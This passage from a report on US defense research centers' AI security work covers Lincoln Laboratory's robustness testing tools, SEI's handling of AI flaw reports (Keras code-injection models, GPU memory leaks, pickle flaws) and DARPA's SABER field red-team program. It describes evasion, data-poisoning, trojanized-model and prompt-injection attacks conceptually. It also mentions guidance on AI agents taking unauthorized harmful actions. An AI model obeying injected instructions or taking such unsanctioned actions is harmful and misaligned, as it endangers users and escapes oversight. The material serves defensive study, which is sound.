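| Ordinary model, weak search | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Hardened model, thorough search | 80% | 80% | 70% | 40% | 10% |

At a limit of 0.5, the weak search makes the ordinary model look more than twice as accurate as it really is under attack.

This kind of error always makes the model look more robust than it is. A successful search produces an altered picture that anyone can confirm defeats the model, but a failed search may have missed one that exists. A measured curve therefore gives an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack.

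A search can be weak because the tester takes too few steps, or because it settles on a change that no small step can improve, even though a more damaging change exists elsewhere. A defense can also hide the gradient. If software rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the model receives it, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search has no direction to follow. An attacker could still get past that defense, for example by using a substitute model to develop the attack.

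Testers can avoid overestimating robustness by running an attack for more steps, starting it from several random points and trying different kinds of attack. They can also raise the limit on how much an attacker may change each picture until the attacker could turn every picture plain gray. If the measured accuracy is still high at that point, the attack's search is faulty.

### What the laboratory told NIST

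In 2021 NIST asked for comments on a planned framework for managing AI risk. Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues answered for the laboratory in *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. They wrote that much academic testing was ad hoc, which made results hard to compare, and they wanted testers to share a common set of attacks. One of their examples is AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They note that it often assesses a defense more reliably than researchers do themselves. One possible reason is that people who have designed a defense may not search hard enough for attacks that break it.

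According to the response, robustness testing also implies that someone has already set a robustness requirement. If the invented models must be at least 50 percent accurate at a limit of 0.5, the ordinary model passes with the weak search and fails with the thorough one. A useful requirement therefore has to specify the search as well as the limit.

Kratkiewicz and colleagues recommend that testers supplement worst-case searches with disturbances that are likely in a system's intended use and common problems such as noise and missing data. Poisoned training data can make the evaluation misleading. They compare this to a network monitor whose developers set its baseline for normal traffic while an intruder was already active. Systems that keep learning after deployment are also hard to evaluate, because nobody knows how they will change after the test.

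The response also recommends tools that would directly help an AI red team. Reverse engineering tools could help the team examine a closed product or find AI components that a supplier had not declared. Testbeds modeled on cyber ranges, the isolated networks where security staff practice attacks, would let testers attack a complete AI system safely. The laboratory also suggests a public list of AI flaws, like those for ordinary software, but warns that a flaw in a model may depend on its particular training data.

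The laboratory advised owners to write response and recovery plans before deploying a system, and to monitor it once in use for systematic queries that might be an attempt to copy the model. Recovery from an evasion attack might include retraining the model on adversarial examples.

The response draws on the laboratory's experience but reports no experiments. It also proposes that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) assess new technology before the government adopts it and provide testbeds for AI hardware. Lincoln Laboratory is an FFRDC and could expect some of that work, so it has an interest in this part of the advice.

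### The responsible AI toolbox

The laboratory had been working on such tools for some time. Its bulletin *Staff Build Robust Algorithms to Strengthen Machine Learning Methods* (June 2020) gives the ultimate goal as supplying robustness tools and best practices suited to national security. Olivia Brown and Michael Yee, who contributed to the NIST response, also wrote the 2022 paper with three others. It introduced two open software libraries, the rAI-toolbox and hydra-zen.

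Soklaski and colleagues thought that much of the existing software was insufficiently tested research code. Some of it suited only one dataset, and some was hard to build on because it tried to support several programming frameworks. They designed the rAI-toolbox only for PyTorch, a framework many developers use to train neural networks.

The toolbox treats a change to a picture as a set of model parameters. PyTorch has optimizers for adjusting parameters, so a tester can search for an attack with almost the same code that a developer uses for training. The tester can also change the limit, loss or search method without rewriting the rest.

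The same code can solve related problems. If the tester looks for one change that raises the average loss over many pictures, the result is a disturbance that works on many inputs, much like the patches in APL's experiments. A developer can also use the search to strengthen a model:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the worst change for each training picture. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce the average loss on the changed pictures. This is adversarial training, one way to produce a model like the hardened one in the table.

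Another use is to learn what a model associates with a word. The team started with noisy pictures and had the software change them until a robust model recognized a chosen object, which produced images of a black widow, a jay and a burrito.

The second library, hydra-zen, automates the repetition and record keeping. Soklaski and colleagues demonstrated both libraries by computing robustness curves for two models built by other researchers, one standard and one trained to resist changes up to length 1. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images, and set limits on the length of the change at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. The software ran all ten combinations of model and limit, with 20 search steps in each, and saved the full settings of every run so that others could repeat it.

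These limits are small. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1 evenly across them, each value moves by about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 5 of the usual 256 levels. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same length spread evenly moves each value by less than one level. Testers must therefore convert limits before comparing them between pictures of different sizes.

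The demonstration is a published test, unlike the advice to NIST, but its purpose was to show what the software can do. It used public models and pictures, not a military system. The example code runs one kind of attack from a single starting point, so a stronger search might have lowered the curves.

The team also tested the tools. A complicated calculation often has no independent correct answer to check against, so they checked properties that should hold for any input. For example, projecting a change twice must give the same result as projecting it once. In the example above, (0.15, 0.20) is already at the limit, so a second projection should leave it unchanged. Another program generates many varied inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule.

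Such checks catch programming mistakes, but software can follow every rule and still search too briefly. The tester must also choose the limit and judge whether it resembles anything a real attacker could do.

### Common test software for the Defense Department

The rAI-toolbox became part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program run by the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to supply the department with common AI test software. CDAO's slide deck *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) described the aim as a set of test tools that work together. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) gives three reasons for the effort: the department's testers lacked knowledge of AI, tools were hard to use across its many computing environments, and few tools reproduced realistic operating conditions.

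JATIC covers only tests of AI models, and it began with image classifiers and object detectors. CDAO separately addresses how a model works within a larger system, how people use it, and how it performs in realistic missions against realistic adversaries.

The office also wants its guidance to get testers with no AI expertise to "an ~80-90% solution". That would be a large improvement for routine testing, but it is less reassuring for attack testing because an adversary will look for the weaknesses that the standard tests miss.

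The 2024 slides credit "MIT" with two of the tools, the rAI-toolbox and the "jatic toolbox". The second appears to be an earlier version of Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering (MAITE), because the descriptions nearly match. MIT holds the copyright to MAITE, and PyPI, a public index of software packages, lists its code at "mit-ll-ai-technology". Lincoln Laboratory abbreviates its own name as MIT LL, so the evidence for the laboratory's role is strong even though the slides don't name it. Other tools, including Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox from the GARD program, came from companies.

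MAITE addresses the problem of combining parts from different makers. MIT's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) lists interfaces for five kinds of component:

- models
- datasets
- dataloaders, which deliver the data in batches
- augmentations, which alter the data
- metrics, which score the results

Each interface is a short list of the functions a component must have and the kinds of data those functions accept and return. Any component that meets the list will work, so one evaluation routine can load a batch of pictures, alter them, pass them to a model and score the answers, even if different people wrote each part independently. MIT's *protocols (by AI problem)* (2024) covers image classification and object detection, the subjects JATIC began with.

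A tester with four models, three datasets and five ways of altering pictures has 60 possible combinations, each of which might need its own code. With shared interfaces, the tester needs at most 12 adapters, one for each model, dataset and type of alteration.

The company Kitware contributed the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which alters pictures as a real sensor might. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes adapters that turn these alterations into MAITE augmentations. Another tool, XAITK, highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a model. Connecting a tool to MAITE still takes some work. For object detection, XAITK's developers considered either replacing their own interface with MAITE's or writing a wrapper around it, according to XAITK's *JATIC*.

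MAITE may suit tests of natural disturbances better than white-box attacks. A tester can measure the effect of blur with only the picture and the model's answer, but a white-box attack such as projected gradient descent also needs the gradient. The package description on PyPI gives "an inference-mode object detector" as an example of a MAITE type, meaning a model that takes in pictures and returns answers. Such an interface doesn't have to provide a gradient, so a tester might need an additional connection to run the attack.

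Good evidence shows that the laboratory's software exists and that other toolmakers have connected to it. The software also seems to be actively maintained, since Anaconda's package listing, *maite*, shows an update on February 25, 2026. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* directs military organizations to JATIC for testing. But the 2024 slides name no military program that had used the tools, and they don't report whether the tools help testers find more weaknesses.

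### Current work on AI security

In the outlook section of its 2025 impact report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory says it plans to work with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to create processes for assessing and improving the security of AI systems in critical missions. The report describes no attack on an AI system and gives no test results.

The agenda for Lincoln Laboratory's workshop on recent advances in AI for national security (RAAINS), held March 23 to 26, 2026, includes a session called "AI Red Teaming" (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *7th RAAINS Workshop*, 2026). Only people with access to sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely held intelligence, could attend.

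Two of the three speakers scheduled for that session work at Lincoln Laboratory. Jeff Arena's talk was a case study of AI testing for a mission, and Ben Miller's was on security assessments of open-weight language models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, so attackers have white-box access from the start. The third speaker, Deepu Jose of Sandia National Laboratories, was to discuss red teaming of whole AI systems.

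Two days earlier, Swaroop Vattam and Michael Yee of Lincoln Laboratory were due to speak about evaluating generative AI models for trade-offs between performance and trustworthiness. Yee is also named on the toolbox paper and the NIST response, which suggests some continuity between the laboratory's work on small changes in pictures and its work on models that produce text or images.

The agenda lists only titles and speakers, so it indicates the talks' subjects but not their results. The title of Miller's talk makes it likely that laboratory staff have assessed the security of language models, but it doesn't show which models they chose, how they attacked them or what they found. Neither the agenda nor the impact report mentions a standing AI red team at the laboratory. The work behind these talks could have come from a permanent group or from separate projects for different sponsors.

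## How the Software Engineering Institute handles reports of AI flaws

Testing at MITRE, APL and Lincoln Laboratory usually produces findings, while SEI's best-documented work on AI responds to findings that others report.

### Why SEI formed a response team for AI

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) was receiving reports about AI before SEI had a team to handle them. In the Federal News Network interview *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Greg Touhill, director of SEI's CERT Division, said the reports covered attacks on supply chains, algorithms and hardware, as well as scans by people trying to learn the design of someone else's model. He called some of the flaws "self-inflicted wounds" because developers had neglected good software engineering in a race to market.

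SEI created the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in response. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports that the team was partly operational in August 2023 and fully operational in October. The article covers a talk at the RSA security conference by Touhill and Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team. SEI's November announcement came after the team had started work. Carnegie Mellon University also gave the team the job of supporting the response capabilities required by a presidential executive order on AI.

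AISIRT shares a reporting website and a process with CERT/CC, so it can be seen as extra expertise within CERT/CC's system. It includes machine learning practitioners, network engineers, system administrators and threat researchers, and can call on specialists elsewhere in the university. It has four parts: incident response, tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that tracks developments in AI threats. McIlvenny estimated in 2024 that at least 20 percent of this structure would have to change.

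The team uses "vulnerability" to cover ordinary software flaws, the weaknesses studied in adversarial machine learning, and flaws that allow combined attacks on AI and computer networks. AISIRT says it focuses on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use or are interested in.

### From a report to a public note

Reports reach staff through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), CERT/CC's online platform. Staff first decide whether the reported behavior is a vulnerability. According to the SEI paper *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), CERT/CC counts a problem as a vulnerability if it lets someone break an explicit or implicit security policy. An explicit policy is written down, while an implicit policy is what users reasonably expect, for example that opening a picture won't delete their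 files.

The next task is to reproduce the problem. In ordinary software, the same version and input should usually produce the same failure. Touhill said this is harder with AI, because a system may run across several companies' clouds and a model that keeps learning may never return to the state it failed in. It can also be extremely difficult to tell an attack from a defect. Failures should be easier to reproduce in a model with fixed parameters, if whoever reported the flaw saved the exact input.

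Reviewers sometimes make mistakes. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database*, the public list of its findings, shows at least three retractions in 2026, though none concerned AI.

Once staff accept a report, they look for other products with the same flaw. In September 2023 CERT/CC began telling chip makers about LeftoverLocals, a flaw that the security company Trail of Bits had found in graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large models. On affected chips, one program could read working data that another had left in a small local memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how an attacker could use the flaw to listen in on a language model's responses.

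SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via LeftoverLocals* reports that some chips from the four companies named in its title had the flaw, while Nvidia and Arm confirmed that theirs did not. Intel did not respond, but Trail of Bits tested at least one Intel chip and found no leak. AMD promised protection starting in March 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the remedy as a new operating mode that stops programs from running in parallel on the chip and clears its registers, which hold working data, between programs.

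Trail of Bits published its account on January 16, 2024, 127 days after CERT/CC first contacted the makers on September 11, 2023. AMD's customers learned of the flaw about two months before they could expect a fix. To protect themselves in the meantime, they would have had to change the source code of every program that used the local memory.

During private coordination, the people involved keep a flaw secret under an embargo so that makers can prepare a fix. Touhill said in his interview that all the AI reports CERT/CC had received by then were under embargo. Embargoes protect users, but they also mean that outsiders see only the cases that are eventually published.

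CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note that describes the flaw, the remedy and each maker's response. The note often includes an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the worldwide catalog of software flaws that MITRE leads. CERT/CC is one of the organizations that can assign these identifiers. Organizations can easily overlook a flaw without one, because commercial scanners look for CVE entries that match the software on a network. Spring and colleagues also infer from federal rules that US civilian agencies have to patch only flaws with a CVE identifier.

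### The Keras case from report to fix

CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) concerns Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks with Google's TensorFlow software. A developer builds a Keras model from layers. Most layers do fixed kinds of arithmetic, but a Lambda layer can contain any Python code the developer writes. Saving the model also saves that code.

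An attacker could take a popular model, add a Lambda layer that passes its input along unchanged but also copies files from the computer, and share the altered model online. Anyone who loads it in an older version of Keras may run the hidden code with all the permissions of their own program. The model's predictions would stay the same, so an accuracy test would not detect the code.

CERT/CC calls this a way to "trojanize" a model, but TrojAI's detectors looked for a different kind of backdoor. The hidden behavior here is outside the model's parameters, so a detector that analyzes only the parameters could fail to flag a Keras model that steals files.

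| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 2023 | Date of a public post on malicious models that CERT/CC later cited |
| January 10, 2024 | CERT/CC notified Google |
| February 23, 2024 | Date on which the flaw became public, according to CERT/CC |
| April 16, 2024 | CERT/CC published its note and recorded Google's position |
| April 18, 2024 | CERT/CC made its last revision |

CERT/CC names no outside finder, so it is unclear who made the original report. The case was published 97 days after the notice to Google, and much of the disagreement was about whether the flaw was a vulnerability. Google thought TensorFlow's documentation sufficiently covered the matter by warning that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. CERT/CC answered that many newer developers don't know this and expect a downloaded model to only compute predictions. In terms of CERT/CC's definition,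 Google's explicit policy differed from the users' implicit one.

CERT/CC published the note anyway, with the identifier CVE-2024-3660, to give users a reason to upgrade. The 2020 CVE rules, which Spring and colleagues quote, gave assigning organizations this discretion. CERT/CC had the better argument, because Keras 2.13 already refused by default to load Lambda layers from files in the newest format, a check the developers would not have needed if a warning in the documentation had been enough.

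The remedy was to upgrade to version 2.13 or later, leave the "safe mode" setting on, and save models in the newest format. For users who couldn't upgrade, CERT/CC recommended running the model in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it.

Because of the dispute, the machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note lists Google's products as "known not affected" and lists no affected products. The accompanying text describes the flaw correctly, but a program that checked only the product list could miss it.

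Similar flaws have appeared since. CERT/CC warned in 2024 that Keras did not apply the safety check to models in older file formats. A year later, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9905* described an attack through one of those formats, in which Keras ignored safe mode even when the user had turned it on. *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a third flaw that followed in July 2026. Safe mode can be on, off or unset. Leaving it unset was supposed to block hidden code, but Keras 3.14.0 treated unset as off. Neither entry shows that CERT/CC handled the later flaws.

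### A weakness that no patch removes

Each of the Keras flaws is a mistake that a programmer can find and correct. In March 2020, more than three years before AISIRT existed, CERT/CC published a note on a weakness that nobody knows how to correct. Someone who can influence a model's inputs can force wrong answers from any neural network trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce error. The note defines the weakness in terms of two inputs, x and x′, for which

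‖x − x′‖ < ε, while f(θ̂, x) = y and f(θ̂, x′) = y′

Here f is the network, θ̂ is its set of trained parameters, and y is the label for the original input x. The altered input x′ differs from x by less than ε but gets a different label, y′, which the attacker can choose. This is the evasion attack described in earlier sections.

CERT/CC calls ε "arbitrary", which is too strong if the word means as small as the attacker likes. In the made-up example used to explain robustness curves, no change smaller than 0.1 made the model fail on a picture it had got right. All such networks may be vulnerable, but some take much larger changes to fool than others. CERT/CC also knew of attacks that needed anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

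The note gives two examples of the possible harm besides the eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. Attackers can make a speech recognition system transcribe a recording as words of their choice. In March 2019, researchers made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on a closed road course.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, and other layers of protection around the model. It also warned that cleaning up the input or hiding the gradient fails against an attacker who knows about the defense.

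| | Keras note, 2024 | Misclassification note, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | Older versions load and run code stored in a model file | Neural networks trained by gradient descent respond wrongly to crafted inputs |
| Makers notified | Google | None |
| CVE identifier | CVE-2024-3660 | None listed |
| Remedy | Upgrade and keep safe mode on | No complete remedy known |
| How an owner can check | Look up the software version and file format | Attack the particular model and measure the result |

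The 2020 note has a severity score of 0 because nobody filled in any part of the score, so the zero doesn't mean the weakness is harmless. A security team that sorted its work by score would still put this note last.

Three of the note's four authors also wrote the 2020 paper with April Galyardt. They wanted to know what would happen if weaknesses in machine learning received CVE identifiers, as code errors do. Researchers already knew these weaknesses well but had no clear way to communicate with the people who run the systems. A shared identifier might give both groups a common way to refer to a weakness.

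The CVE program set a partial precedent when it gave an identifier to a weakness in MD5, an algorithm that produces short fingerprints of files. MD5 users could switch to a stronger algorithm, but users of neural networks have no equally good replacement. A single identifier for gradient descent would also apply to nearly every neural network in use, so it wouldn't help an owner decide what to fix first. An identifier for each trained model would be more specific, but retraining might only change which inputs fool the model.

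SEI's leaders and some outside researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. The first lesson Touhill and McIlvenny presented at RSA was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found in 2022 that flaws in machine learning are often fundamentally different from ordinary cyber flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that such flaws need a specialized disclosure process.

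Both sides have good evidence for part of the problem. The Keras and LeftoverLocals reports went through the existing process without a new theory of disclosure. The misclassification note did not fit that process because there was no maker to notify, no version to upgrade and no date on which anyone could call the problem fixed.

### The public caseload

Infosecurity Magazine's report on the RSA talk gives no number of cases, and a total for 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, if SEI has published one. The best available substitute is the public list of vulnerability notes. At least 12 notes from January to September 2026 concern AI software, judging by their titles:

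| Published in 2026 | Software | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| January 16 | The Librarian | Exposed internal system data |
| March 2 | MS-Agent | Failure to check commands before running them |
| March 12 | SGLang | Code execution through unsafe "pickle" data |
| March 30 | CrewAI | Several flaws, including code execution and access to local files |
| April 20 | SGLang | Code execution through a chat template in a model file |
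| April 22 | Ollama | Memory leak that an attacker can exploit remotely |
| May 18 | SGLang | Two code execution flaws and one file path flaw |
| September 1 | Hugging Face Transformers | Remote code written to disk before the user consents |
| September 11 | ExLlamaV3 | Denial of service |
| September 16 | MLflow | Bypass of a control on pickle data |
| September 16 | Sentry Seer | Attacker's input executed with high privileges |
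| September 23 | Kotaemon | Poor authorization checks in multi-user chat |

AI is still a small part of CERT/CC's work. From August 10 to September 11, 2026, it published 13 entries, and only those on Transformers and ExLlamaV3 were clearly about AI software. Most of the 15 newest entries in late October were about ordinary software. The list doesn't show which cases AISIRT handled, and it leaves out cases that are under embargo or were resolved without a note.

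Pickle is a Python format that can store code together with data, like a Keras file with a Lambda layer. In its 2024 Keras note, CERT/CC advised developers not to use pickle in sensitive applications. The SGLang and MLflow notes show that pickle was still causing security flaws two years later, so publishing an explanation of the problem evidently didn't stop other developers from repeating it.

None of the 12 titles describes a general weakness of learned models, as the 2020 note did. This is only weak evidence for SEI's view that AI flaws are mostly familiar software flaws, because CERT/CC built its process for code errors, and people who find those know to report them there. Someone who finds a sticker that makes an image classifier fail may publish a paper instead.

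The two kinds of flaw can also occur together. MS-Agent did not properly check commands before sending them to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. An attacker might use prompt injection to make the language model write a harmful command, which would then run without a proper check to stop it. Adding that check is often more practical than making the model harder to deceive.

In the RSA talk, Touhill and McIlvenny also said that flaws occur throughout an AI system, that the system's complexity makes them difficult to diagnose, and that adequate tools for finding AI vulnerabilities did not yet exist. These were early conclusions from a little over six months of work, and Touhill said there were still far more questions than answers about AI security.

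### FLARE-AI

Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), a public reporting platform announced in July 2026, may bring SEI more reports about models themselves. SEI staff helped researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits develop it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The idea came from a 2024 workshop whose participants wanted standard reports for AI flaws and better ways to share them.

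Anyone can fill in a form on the FLARE-AI website, which produces a standard report that other software can read. The user then chooses where to send it, which can include SEI, government agencies, incident databases, model developers and the websites that host models. Greg Strom, an SEI software engineer, worked on connecting FLARE-AI to VINCE. When a report reaches VINCE, staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review it and, if it merits action, contact the affected companies.

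McIlvenny, an adviser to the project, says people often report an AI flaw to one company without checking whether other products share it. Checking is especially important for evasion attacks and prompt injection, since an attack on one model often transfers to others. CERT/CC can contact many companies at once and assign a CVE identifier, which a person reporting a single flaw usually can't do.

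The choice of recipients could cause problems, however. A user might send a report both to CERT/CC, which would want time to coordinate privately, and to an incident database that makes it public. An open form may also attract many weak reports that somebody has to review. The university's announcement gives no figures on how many reports have arrived or led to a fix.

Some AI incidents involve no attacker. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices for cases where an AI agent takes significant harmful or unauthorized actions that nobody told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so they don't classify those cases primarily as failures of control. NIST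 is considering a similar division in its main guide to incident response, with one part for cyberattacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

This division will be difficult to apply at the start of a case. Given Touhill's point about telling attacks from defects, responders may have to investigate an agent's behavior before they know which guidance covers it.

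### SEI's research on attacking models

SEI also attacks models itself. Its Secure AI Lab looks for vulnerabilities in models and data, measures their effects, and builds tests and defenses for the Defense Department, according to SEI's *Our Research*. The lab is in SEI's AI Division, not the CERT Division, where McIlvenny works. SEI's job advertisement *Senior Machine Learning Engineer, Secure AI Lab* describes adversaries who try to make a system learn, do or reveal something it shouldn't. "Learn" corresponds to data poisoning, "do" to evasion attacks, and "reveal" to attacks that extract private data or the model itself.

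The clearest results come from the TrojAI program. SEI's tests of unreliable triggers and its backdoor triggered by a whole topic would both help an AI red team, because they show which attacks a standard detector is likely to miss.

SEI's leaders draw on the older practice of cyber red teaming, in which a team tries, with permission, to break into an organization's computers, in their approach to AI red teaming. At RSA, Touhill and McIlvenny recommended red teaming throughout an AI system's development because serious weaknesses are easier to fix when a team finds them early.

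The comparison is useful because a cyber red team normally works toward a goal, such as reaching a protected file, and may use any weakness to get there. Many tests of generative AI only send prompts to a model and record bad answers. An answer that contains a dangerous command matters much more if other software will run the command, and a team that tests only the model can't tell whether that will happen. Microsoft's exercise against its Azure service, described earlier, combined an ordinary break-in with an attack on a model.

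Cyber red teams can often confirm a repair by repeating the attack, but a language model may refuse a harmful request once and obey it the next time, or refuse one wording and obey another. Testers therefore need to report how often an attack succeeds over many attempts. If a repeated attack fails once, that is only weak evidence that the developer has fixed the problem.

The public evidence suggests that AISIRT mainly responds to flaws that others have found. It has tools for discovering vulnerabilities and a mandate to do research, but the public notes contain far better evidence of coordination than of attacks by the team. The best evidence of attack research comes from elsewhere in SEI. Outsiders can't calculate how the team divides its time, and its unpublished work for defense sponsors could change this conclusion.

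### What the team can do for classified systems

AISIRT's focus on national security is hard to see in its public output, since the 2026 notes on AI cover software that anyone might use. The notes may still help the armed forces. If a classified system contains SGLang or Keras, its operators can read the public note, check their version and upgrade without telling outsiders that they use the software.

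The process works less well for a flaw found only in a secret system. Operators would need a secure way to report it, and CERT/CC staff would need clearance to examine the model and its data. CERT/CC could not publish the details or send them to many companies. Even asking a supplier about a component might reveal what the military uses. Touhill said that SEI had been working with the Defense Department through its sponsors and had briefed the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks. SEI could plausibly help in private through those contacts, but he did not describe a process for classified reports.

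Weaknesses in a secret learned model would be harder still to handle. A public note can warn that neural networks are open to evasion attacks, as CERT/CC's 2020 note did, but it can't show how large a change to the input would fool a particular target recognition model. To find out, the model's owner would have to arrange an attack test with the actual sensors under realistic conditions.

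## Taking attacks into the field: DARPA's SABER program

DARPA is paying for attack tests of this kind through its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program. DARPA wants to build an AI red team that can serve as a model, try it out on an autonomous ground vehicle and then on drones, and leave the department with tools and methods that other teams can use. It announced the program in March 2025, and the earliest contracts on record began in February 2026.

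### What earlier tests left out

The program's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings." DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the model's internals. The narrator of a DARPA video, transcribed in Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER*, makes the milder claim that nobody had "thoroughly" demonstrated such attacks in an operational context.

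The milder claim fits the evidence better. RAND's researchers had used a drone to film a Jeep with printed patches on it, and others had misled a Tesla with stickers on a closed road. These were physical tests, but none involved a military system carrying out a mission.

The program's manager, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, went further and told potential bidders that operational AI red teaming "does not exist" (Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). His claim is hard to reconcile with Mikel Rodriguez's account of a Defense Department AI red team that worked on systems already in use. Rodriguez's team may have tested models without taking whole systems into the field, or its field tests may be secret. Bastian was also making the case for a new program, so he had a reason to emphasize the gap.

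Bastian compares AI testing with ordinary cybersecurity, where the department has six phases of testing that end with a team attacking the system as an adversary would. For AI, he lists only rough versions of the first three, with testers looking for flaws in isolation. He adds that the department has no suitable proving ground and no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve in practice. This is reasonable for a single attack such as a printed patch, which glare, weather and awkward viewing angles tend to weaken, but less convincing when an adversary combines methods. For example, someone who breaks into a network and copies a model can then attack it with white-box access. Bastian says in DARPA's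 article that nobody has fully explored such combinations.

### Which parts of a system the team may attack

Testing has been "overly focused on the model," Bastian said in an interview, SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. A military vehicle's model depends on many other components, and DARPA allows the red team to attack any of these:

- the surroundings that the sensors observe
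- the sensors' data feeds
- the systems that store and sort the data
- the process that trains and evaluates the model
- the software that delivers the model to the vehicle
- the software that runs the model there

The team may use physical objects, adversarial machine learning, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, which uses directed energy to disturb sensors or signals, but the attack must work by making the AI fail. For example, the team may break into a computer to copy or alter the model, but it may not take over the steering directly.

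A real enemy would not follow that rule. SABER can therefore show how much risk the AI adds to a vehicle, but not how easily an enemy could stop the vehicle by other means.

DARPA also excludes generative models, which produce text or images. The systems in the exercises use discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by finding objects in a picture. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red teaming language models but wasn't focusing on the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

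The program also excludes work on improving defenses. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, says the agency is interested in assessing vulnerabilities but "not interested in defense". The red team will give feedback to the systems' developers, who will have to arrange any repairs outside SABER, so the program could succeed by producing better attacks without making any vehicle safer.

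### Two exercises

The program lasts 24 months. DARPA has published the length of each stage but not the calendar dates. The dates below are estimates based on a start date of February 1, 2026, when BAE Systems' contract began, according to HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE030* (2026).

| Program months | Stage | Estimated dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Preparation | February to May 2026 |
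| 5 to 13 | Ground vehicle exercise | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| 14 to 22 | Drone exercise | March to November 2027 |
| 23 and 24 | Final reports and handover | December 2027 to January 2028 |

Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools and methods, to set a baseline. The later experiments add the tools that companies develop for the program. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

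In the ground exercise, an autonomous vehicle has to cross terrain to reach a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the drone exercise, the team tries to make helicopter-like drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. Engineers are adding AI to these drones so that they can finish a mission even if jamming cuts off the operator, but the AI also gives an enemy a model to deceive.

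The two systems present different problems for an attacker. The ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths, so the team can guess where to place an object and from what angle the vehicle will see it. But the vehicle is likely to carry cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so an attack that fools only the cameras may fail. The drone probably has just cameras and perhaps a thermal sensor, but it can approach from any direction. APL's experiments suggest the viewing angle matters, since patches almost never worked when seen from a steep angle.

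Bastian argues that methods developed on two such different systems should also apply to new ones. Success on both would be better evidence than success on one, but two systems are still a small sample. Because the systems differ in many ways, if attacks worked better on the drone, testers could not tell from that comparison alone whether the reason was its sensors, movement or software.

The red team starts with some general information about each system but no passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters, and must gain access as part of the attack. DARPA also plans to vary how much the team knows, from white-box through gray-box and black-box to "hidden-box" access. It does not define "hidden-box", which presumably means that the attacker can't even query the model. The two plans are compatible if the organizers release extra information for particular trials.

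Varying attackers' access to a model could show how much secrecy protects it, which laboratory studies leave open. If attacks work almost as well with hidden-box access as with white-box access, keeping the model secret provides little protection. If they mostly fail without the model's parameters, the military should put more effort into guarding its model files.

The exercises also include a working system for retraining the model, so the red team can try data poisoning. DARPA does not guarantee that the developers will train on the altered data. This uncertainty makes the exercises more realistic than the TrojAI tests, in which the examiners planted the backdoors themselves. It also makes a failed attempt harder to interpret, because the model may have resisted the poisoned data or may never have been trained on it.

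### Where the research centers fit

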